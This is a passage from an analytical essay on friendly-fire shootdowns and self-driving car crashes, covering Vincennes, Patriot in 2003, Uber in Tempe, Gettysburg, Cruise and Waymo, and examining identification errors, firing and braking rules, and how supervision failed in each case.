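The public version of Fogarty's report omits most of the rules of engagement but keeps the main principle, that a captain's first responsibility is to defend the ship from an attack or the threat of an imminent one. The United States had already loosened the rules after the attack on *Stark*. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, President Reagan widened them again after the battle of 18 April 1988 to let US ships engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. This change did not concern aircraft, but it gave the Navy more occasions to fight under the airways. The day after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times (1988) described "hair-trigger rules of engagement" that let commanders shoot at any target whose movements seemed to threaten US forces.

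The label "unknown, assumed enemy" fitted this approach, as did Crowe's defence of Rogers. In his endorsement of Fogarty's inquiry, Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gun battle "until proved otherwise".

This reverses the usual burden of proof, and Flight 655 had few ways to show that it was not a threat. Crowe gave little weight to its civilian transponder code or to its position in an airway. He pointed out that airways covered more than half the Gulf and that an attacker might fly in one to confuse its target.

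To see the effect of the assumption, suppose that one in ten aircraft flying from Bandar Abbas towards the ship during a gun battle was an attacker and the rest were airliners. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is an attacker by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an attacker is to produce that evidence as an airliner is. All the numbers in the table are invented.

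| Evidence, added in turn | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off towards the ship during the battle | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Does not answer radio warnings | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Flies straight at the ship | 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Appears to send an F-14's code | 20 | 80 to 9 | 90% |
| Climbs steadily | ¼ | 20 to 9 | 69% |

With a threshold of 89 per cent, Rogers should have held fire until he heard about the military code. He should then have fired, unless he learned that the aircraft was climbing. In this example, the false code and the false report of a descent would both have been decisive.

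Crowe thought neither was. If the rules obliged Rogers to treat an unknown aircraft as an F-14, Crowe was right, because Rogers would have fired even at a 31 per cent probability that the aircraft was hostile. Under the formula, that would make sense only if an attack was expected to kill more than about 650 people. The main objection to "assumed hostile" is that it made most of the evidence irrelevant.

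The starting figure of one in ten may be much too high. Fogarty counted ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in the week ending 13 July. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, and Fogarty knew of no case of an Iranian F-14 bombing one. But Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during the April battle. Even if attackers and airliners had been equally common, the first three rows would have given 80 per cent, still below the threshold.

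The rule has a reasonable defence. The label did not require anyone to fire. US ships issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown without destroying an airliner, so crews could evidently assume that a track was hostile and still let it pass. A crew that assumed every unknown aircraft was harmless might be hit as *Stark* was. A captain also cannot multiply probabilities during a gun battle, with less than five minutes to decide. Crowe wrote that commanding officers have to "go with the weight of evidence".

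That is a good argument for a simple rule, but a simple rule can still include a check. Crowe himself recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report, such as one of a descent, especially if it came just as the captain was about to fire. If this had been the practice on *Vincennes*, the captain's air-warfare adviser could have corrected the report of a descent within a few seconds.

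### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The invented figure of one in ten is a base rate, meaning how common a kind of object is before there is any evidence about a particular one. The real figures from the 2003 Iraq war are nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot batteries and about 41,000 sorties flown by coalition aircraft. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft.

There was one wrongful engagement for every 20,500 friendly sorties, which sounds extremely safe. But Hawley points out that two of the 11 engagements by US units were fratricides, or 18 per cent, a rate that Fort Bliss's commander found unacceptable. Both figures describe the same mistakes. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, with the same two errors, the rate would have been about 2 per cent (2 of 92), even though Patriot would have been no better at telling aircraft from missiles.

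The 18 per cent is therefore a poor measure of the system's accuracy, but it gives the chance that a launch in that war was a mistake, which is close to what someone writing a firing rule needs to know. When real missiles are rare, a larger share of alarms are false, so a crew needs stronger evidence before it fires.

Neither figure suits the F/A-18 well, because that shootdown began with a phantom track. The number of phantoms depended on interference between radars, so dividing by the number of sorties is rather misleading. A better measure would compare false missiles with real ones. Nobody has published a count, but according to Riggs's sources, 15 false missiles appeared on one battery's screen the next day. Patriot engaged fewer real missiles than that in the whole war, so the symbol for a ballistic missile on that screen was weak evidence that a missile existed.

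US batteries engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, nine of them correctly, and one track as an anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. A single case proves little, but it fits the RAF board's complaint that the criteria were too broad. Commanders could have required more evidence to engage a track as an anti-radiation missile than as a ballistic missile, without buying a better sensor.

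The potential losses were different too. When an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, it damaged the radar and hurt nobody. If such a missile would kill one person on average, and mistakenly shooting down an aircraft would kill the two people aboard, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 per cent. But a battery without a radar cannot stop the next ballistic missile, and commanders feared chemical warheads. If losing the radar would lead to 100 deaths on average, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. These losses are invented, but they show why a commander could not set a sensible rule for self-defence without knowing what the radar was protecting and whether a neighbouring battery could take over.

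The actual rule was much cruder, because it let a single battery with no view of the wider airspace act on its own perception. Caplin (2004), a statement to Parliament by the defence minister Ivor Caplin, noted that the battery had followed this rule but listed the rule itself as a contributory factor.

Still, the Army did not know beforehand that Iraq would fire so few missiles. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and none of the missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths. In a war with hundreds of missiles, a slower rule might have led to more deaths than the two shootdowns did. This is a reason to have started the war with the rule, but a less convincing reason to keep it on 2 April, by which time a battery had already shot down an allied aircraft and crews had been seeing false missiles for weeks.

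### The last 1.2 seconds in Tempe

Uber's rule had the opposite fault, because it withheld braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. The speeds in the NTSB's timeline make it possible to estimate what other rules would have achieved.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of collision. A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d slows from speed v to √(v² − 2ad). Braking immediately at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed to √(373 − 312) = 7.8 metres per second (about 17.5 mph).

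But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If braking builds up at a steady rate j, a car with initial speed v loses ½jt² of speed in t seconds and travels vt − jt³/6. At Uber's limit, the car would have reached Herzberg after 1.23 seconds, before it was braking at full strength, and hit her at nearly 35 mph.

| Response starting 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of collision |
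|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Braking up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (the limits in March 2018) | 35 mph |
| Braking up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (the later limit) | 23 mph |
| Braking at 7 m/s² at once | 17.5 mph |
| Braking at 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The last row uses 0.92 g, the average deceleration that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. All the estimates ignore delays in the computer and the brakes, which would matter because the car covered almost two metres every tenth of a second. The car probably could not have stopped in time, but it could have hit Herzberg much more slowly.

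Removing the much-criticized one-second delay would have achieved little by itself. Even with the hardest braking Uber allowed, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 35 mph, and Uber had programmed the software not to brake that hard when a collision was unavoidable. The limit on how fast braking could build up made more difference than the delay, and the rule against braking only to soften an impact made the other settings almost irrelevant.

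Recognising the danger earlier would have helped most. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and steady braking at 4.2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. Because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, the car would have needed to reach about 5.3 metres per second squared, which the rules permitted. The car could still have stopped within the limits on braking and its build-up until about 2.2 seconds before impact, a full second before the software recognised the emergency. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path by then, the emergency rule would never have applied. This supports the view that identification and path prediction were at fault.

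### What Volvo's brakes might have done

Volvo's simulations of City Safety, its own collision-avoidance system, which Uber had switched off, are the best evidence that the braking rule mattered as well. Volvo tested 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing. According to the NTSB, the system in the simulations warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

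City Safety thus began to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. With almost the same warning, it usually prevented the collision by braking hard at once. It could do this without stopping the car completely, because slowing the car gave Herzberg time to walk out of the way. The same effect would have helped Uber's car a little. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have delayed its arrival by about 0.4 seconds, during which Herzberg would have walked another two or three feet.

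Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how the car would have responded to her than about whether it would have detected her. A physical test provides some evidence about detection. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model of Volvo at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it, but the NTSB does not report how often each happened. The NTSB also cites a European test in which a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe was travelling.

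### Why Uber had held back the brakes

Uber had reason to worry that braking for false alarms would lead to rear-end crashes. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle ran into the back of the test car in 25 of them, and the test car struck something in only two. The NTSB does not say how many of the rear-end crashes followed sudden braking, so these figures do not prove that the fear was justified. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre might be "reasonable from a technical perspective".

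The firing threshold applies to braking too, with C₁ as the cost of a needless emergency stop and C₂ as the cost of hitting someone. If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless stop (another invented figure), the car should brake hard whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Such a car would brake for many shadows, and if this caused more rear-end crashes, C₁ would have to rise. But no pair of costs can justify Uber's rule that the car would not brake during the suppressed second even if the software was certain of a collision, because that amounts to a threshold above 100 per cent.

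Uber's car could also have checked the alarm while braking. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared for half a second loses about 8 mph, and can speed up again if there is nothing there. A false warning sound does even less harm, so the warning should have had the lowest threshold. City Safety worked this way in the simulation, warning the driver more than a second before it braked. Uber's car gave no audible warning when it began to suppress braking.

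Uber abandoned the rule after the crash. According to the NTSB's automation report, the new software brakes as soon as it detects an emergency, even if braking can only soften the impact, and braking can build up four times as fast. Uber first shortened the period during which braking was suppressed and tested the effect, then eliminated that period. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased.

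This weakens Uber's original argument, but less than it seems to, because the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 metres per second squared, a car at that speed can stop in about 11 metres under the new limits, compared with about 32 metres from 45 mph. The software can therefore wait until an object is much closer, and its classification more certain, before braking. Uber had shown that it did not need action suppression at low speed. It is harder to say whether it could have done without it on Mill Avenue in March 2018, with software that kept reclassifying what it detected.

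### The safe default

When a machine is in doubt, the safe action depends on what it controls. For a weapon, it is usually to hold fire, because an unfired missile cannot hit an airliner. A car at 45 mph is already dangerous, and if it does nothing it will hit whatever is in front of it. Uber's rule was to put off emergency braking until the system was sure, as though braking were a drastic act, rather like firing a weapon.

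Regulators had already described a better default for cars. Arizona's order of 1 March 2018 required cars with nobody inside to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if their automated system failed. The requirement did not cover Uber's car, and might not have helped anyway, because the car reported no failure. To help Herzberg, such a rule would have had to require the car to slow down when its system was uncertain for several seconds about an object near its path.

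Gentle, early braking usually benefits a car's occupants, the driver behind and the pedestrian, although a car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash. Holding fire, by contrast, protects the people in an unknown aircraft but exposes the people the weapon is there to defend. *Stark*'s crew held fire, which kept the Iraqi pilot safe but left the ship exposed to his missiles. If a Patriot battery holds fire against a real ballistic missile, the missile could land on the troops below. Since no default for these weapons is safe for everyone, the people who write the rules have to decide who should bear the risk, and change that decision when the threat turns out to be smaller than they expected.

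Braking is also easier to reverse than firing. A driver or a computer can release the brakes at any moment. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor only during its seconds of flight, and needs a reason to doubt a track that the screen still shows as a missile. Given equally good evidence, a car should therefore brake much sooner than a battery should fire. Instead, Patriot's automatic mode allowed rapid firing, while Uber's action suppression delayed braking.

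## What happened after systems, rules and training were changed

After the three disasters, armed forces, regulators and companies changed displays, firing rules, training and software. The results provide a rough test of the four explanations, since removing a decisive fault should have made similar accidents rarer. The test is rough because such accidents are rare anyway and several things usually changed at once.

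### A better display for the captain

The shootdown of Iran Air 655 led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to study how stress affects decisions in a ship's combat information centre and what could be done about it. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's first tests, in which experienced Navy teams worked through simulated air-defence missions with their normal displays.

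The teams made several of the mistakes that people had suspected on *Vincennes*. They mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed one track's past actions to another. They also tended to keep their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Capable officers made these errors even in a simulator, which supports the view that the task was too hard to do reliably. The results don't settle why the crew of *Vincennes* reported a descent, because they make both explanations, a confusion of tracks and a fixed expectation, more believable.

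The researchers then built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the fight. One panel plotted a track's altitude and range over time. Another listed the assumptions behind the current assessment of the track and the evidence for and against it. A later version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested in 1988. Eight years after the shootdown, according to Morrison and colleagues, officers using conventional systems still had to work this out for themselves.

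Eight expert teams tested the prototype in simulated peacekeeping missions with many aircraft, some of them highly ambiguous. Each team ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without it.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Identifying the most important tracks | Better early and midway through a scenario; about the same late |
| Defending against imminent threats | Teams more often acted in time |
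| Warning aircraft or locking a radar on them | No difference |
| Talking within the team | Less talk overall, and fewer questions about speed and altitude |
| Officers' rating of its usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

None of these measures counts attacks on harmless aircraft, the mistake that prompted the programme. Acting sooner against threats might have saved the sailors on USS *Stark*, but a crew that already believed an airliner was an F-14 might have fired sooner. The officers thought the panel showing evidence for and against would help prevent such mistakes. But they spent more time on the panels for quick decisions, and would probably do the same in a seven-minute emergency.

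The scores for defensive actions have another weakness. Observers assigned them using a modified version of an existing index of team performance. Johnston, Paris and Smith later wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on this index had been a major challenge.

TADMUS also produced training courses. The full set would have taken about 12½ hours, so Johnston and colleagues kept only the most useful parts, which took 5½. Students took a computer course on decision-making and a short class on teamwork, then practised in a simulator and discussed their team's mistakes after each run. The researchers planned to compare eight teams that had both the training and the new display with eight that had neither, and four teams had finished by June 1999. They reported that the training and the display had each improved performance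 in earlier experiments. Those results are fairly good evidence that crews can learn to follow a confusing situation better, but they don't show whether crews would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The crew of a cruiser of the same class as *Vincennes* made a similar mistake 36 years later. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target after the two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles, and the crew of *Gettysburg* mistook the jets for more cruise missiles.

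Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. AP (2025) wrote that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the aircrew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

*Gettysburg* had much better equipment than *Vincennes*. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes its version of Aegis as one of the most modern in service, with networks that combine data from many sensors. But Link 16, the data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. According to the Navy's investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF sometimes did not display "M5" replies, presumably those in Mode 5, the successor to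 Mode 4.

Two other sources of information were limited. *Gettysburg* had reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

The crew on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty and thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the two jets "unknown". According to Air Force Times, the investigation attributed the mistake partly to a "false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, who was supposed to oversee the engagement, did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of friendly fire.

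Investigators still thought that people could have prevented the shootdown. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigation found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

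The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently in 1988, even though the main Aegis computer on *Vincennes* held correct data, whereas the equipment on *Gettysburg* was partly broken. The cases differ because Rogers had no friendly aircraft due back along the path he was watching, but the comparison suggests that how much blame a captain gets depends on the investigators' standards as well as on the mistake.

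Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the crew of *Gettysburg* relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This was almost the reverse of the error in 1988, when officers on *Vincennes* trusted their colleagues over the computer. Because telling crews to trust the computer would have helped in 1988 but done harm in 2024, somebody should instead compare a label with a second source before firing, and has to know whether that source is working.

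Identification and supervision both failed. The Navy blamed the supervision failure mainly on a lack of practice together. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The rules for firing are harder to judge because the Navy blacked out much of the investigation before publishing it.

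Some of the responsibility lay above the captain. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk, given the state of its equipment and training. The IFF fault also affected more than one ship, and a Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board".

The earlier reforms did not prevent a crew from firing on its own side, even though it had a far more advanced system. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. It is too early to tell whether these changes work.

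### Patriot after the Iraq war

The US military changed Patriot's firing rules first. Patriot batteries already operated under Air Force control, but until April 2003 they could fire in self-defence without asking permission. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away that right. The table lists this and the later remedies.

| Remedy | Fault it addressed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force had to authorise every shot | Response rule | No more Patriot launches in that war |
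| New software, called Post-Deployment Build 6 | Misidentification and other faults seen in 2003 | Fratricides recurred in a 2006 test |
| A larger command team at the battalion | Supervision | The Army included it in the same test |
| Training on false alarms and how to question a label | Supervision | Similar mistakes still happened in tests as of 2017 |
| Mode 5 IFF | Identification | More secure, but it still depends on working equipment |

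Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in Iraq after the Air Force rule took effect. Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at the batteries' area, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened missile defense. Hawley thought the rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

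The Air Force stopped the shootdowns with this rule, without having to improve the software or retrain crews, which shows how much the rules on when to fire mattered. The rule would probably have saved the Tornado, because the battery would have had to ask someone with a wider view of the airspace before firing. However, the request would have had to go through the battery's poor communications, and a headquarters that received the same false label might have approved the shot.

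The Army wanted a remedy that kept Patriot usable in combat. Until then, two people in a van had largely run each battery's engagements. The Army proposed to move the decision to a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, where more people could track the airspace. Hawley compares it with the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. This was an odd model for preventing mistaken shootdowns, because the crew of *Vincennes* had such a centre when they shot down Iran Air 655. The crew of *Gettysburg*, who had one too, later lost track of their own side's aircraft. A bigger team helps only if its members have different information and are willing to disagree.

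The Army tested the centre and the new software together in 2006. From the autumn of 2005, Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare and became alarmed. The soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and they spent too little time on managing an air battle, which was the focus of the test. During the test, fratricides were "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly.

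This result suggests that better software alone would not have solved the problem. But the crews' poor training also makes it hard to tell how much the software had improved. A well-trained crew might have caught the remaining errors, or the software might have been no better than before. To find out, the Army would have needed to test the old and new software with crews trained to the same standard. Its own evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new version than the Army's standard provided.

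According to Hawley, the Army's request to release the software to units mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance. His team then reviewed 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found early signs of the same problems. Officials had often dismissed them as training matters to fix later, and most were never fixed. None of the assessments mentioned *Vincennes*, although researchers had discussed it widely and the ship's system had a good deal in common with Patriot.

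Training has improved since then. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system when they doubt a label. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But in 2017 he wrote that courses were little longer than before and that soldiers still left these jobs before becoming experts. Mistakes were especially likely when a test departed from its script. This supports his view that crews were badly prepared in 2003, and gives some support to his more pessimistic view that people may never supervise such a system reliably.

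### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during a battle that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It said the cause was under investigation.

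The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible for shooting down the three U.S. F-15Es, although the phrase "air defenses" suggests a ground battery and some people assumed that one had fired. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) quotes the Journal's account that one pilot "launched three missiles against the U.S. aircraft", soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ thought this fitted the damage to one of the jets but could not confirm it. CENTCOM declined to comment on the reports, which relied on unnamed officials and early findings.

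If the reports are right, a pilot misidentified friendly aircraft, and whatever check should have stopped the shots failed three times. The shootdown would then not be evidence about Patriot. It is unclear what the pilot saw, what the aircraft's IFF indicated or who had authorised the attack, so it is too early to blame the firing rules or the pilot's supervisors.

A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in the same war was a different kind of mistake. In the air-defence cases, crews had minutes or seconds to identify a moving object, but planners of a strike on a building usually have time to check whether their information about it is still correct. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that the Minab strike killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence about the target. Some accounts also blame over-reliance on AI, but Palantir, whose Maven system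 helped the US military select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On the morning of 8 January 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards near Tehran fired two missiles and shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport. All 176 people aboard died. Iran had just fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its forces expected a counterattack.

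According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the missile unit had recently moved, and its crew had not realigned the system correctly with north, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. The radar detected a real aircraft, but because of this error, an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared on the operator's display to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

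The operator was supposed to get permission before firing. He tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without an answer. On paper, the permission rule was stricter than the one for Patriot batteries in 2003. It failed because the operator could physically launch a missile without permission and treated the lack of a reply as a reason to fire. Requiring authorisation gives little protection unless operators are also told what to do when nobody replies and, preferably, cannot fire while they wait.

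A Canadian government team examined the case because many of the victims had ties to Canada, and published its analysis in June 2021. It found no evidence that Iran had planned to destroy the airliner. It blamed the missile crew and also senior Iranian officials, who had put air defences on high alert near a major airport and left the airspace open to civilian flights. Iran's report concentrated on the chain of errors at the missile unit and gave much less attention to who had allowed the danger to arise.

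The case is hard to attribute to a single cause. Identification failed because of the misalignment, supervision failed because the operator was cut off from his superiors, and the operator broke the rule for firing. Closing the airspace would have protected airline passengers from all three failures. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, had already issued guidance on keeping military activity away from civilian flights in 1990, two years after Iran Air 655, but nobody could force Iran or any other government to follow it.

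### Rules for automated cars after Tempe

Uber changed its supervision of test drivers as well as its braking software. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. These changes addressed the NTSB's main criticisms. There is little evidence of how well they worked, because Uber drove far less than before and agreed to sell its self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

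The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, wanted regulators to look for such weaknesses before a crash. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require a safety assessment from every developer before it tested on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. It also asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage the risk of crashes and inattentive operators.

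NHTSA did not adopt the main recommendation in the following years. It kept the assessments voluntary and in June 2021 ordered companies to report crashes instead. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme to review automated vehicles more closely. Crash reports help regulators find a dangerous fault after it has hurt someone. Before March 2018, they would not have revealed that Uber's software assigned no goal to jaywalkers or that supervisors seldom watched the recordings.

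Regulators went further on automatic braking in ordinary cars. In April 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. The system must brake for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph and detect them in daylight and in the dark. The tests require a car to avoid the pedestrian completely at somewhat lower speeds. NHTSA estimated that the rule, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

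The requirement to work in the dark is important. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. She found that cars with it had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no difference on dark roads without street lights. A rule to brake hard for pedestrians was of little use where the sensors could not detect them, so identification and the response rule had to improve together.

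### A car that misread its own collision

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, the kind of manoeuvre that regulators had recommended as a safe default, and badly injured her by dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

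Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. According to their report, published in January 2024, the car moved the second time because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a minor side collision, which is usually sensible. The car's cameras still captured part of the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track her as a person after the impact.

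The first impact would have been difficult to avoid. The second movement was clearly a failure of the car. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have known there had been a collision and would have checked before driving on.

The software misidentified an event rather than an object. The response rule was also too permissive, because it let the car move after a collision without first establishing where the pedestrian was. A few seconds earlier, the car had been tracking a person directly in front of it, and she had not walked away. A rule that kept the car still until someone had accounted for her would have worked even if the software recorded the wrong type of collision. Human supervision was hardly a factor, since there was no driver and remote staff had almost no time to act.

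Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a similar collision. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the repaired software was never tested for long on public roads.

The case shows that no single maneuver always achieves a "minimal risk condition". Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but the safest action depends on what is around and under the car.

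### Robotaxis without an operator

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, has produced the best evidence on driverless cars. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

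This large difference is relevant to Tempe because Waymo removed the task that Rafaela Vasquez had done so badly, which was watching a machine that rarely fails. The result suggests that a car can be safer with nobody in the driver's seat than with a person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, provided the software is good enough. Removing the operator from Uber's car in 2018 would have been a terrible idea, because its software could not reliably predict that a person would cross the road.

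Waymo employees wrote the study, and its comparisons with human drivers depend on estimates of how many minor crashes people fail to report. The 56.7 million miles it covers are also too few to say much about deaths. The United States has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to be involved in fewer than one death over that distance.

A good overall record can also hide a specific fault. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped with its lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported about 20 similar violations, including some after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for another software update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. The Atlanta car had reportedly stopped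 for the bus at first, which suggests that it detected the bus but then wrongly decided to move on. It may also have failed to see the bus's stop sign or lights from its new position.

Another case, in January 2026, is easier to compare with Tempe. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. The car could not avoid the collision but braked hard to make it less severe, which Uber's 2018 software would not have done. NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car should have been driving more slowly so close to a school.
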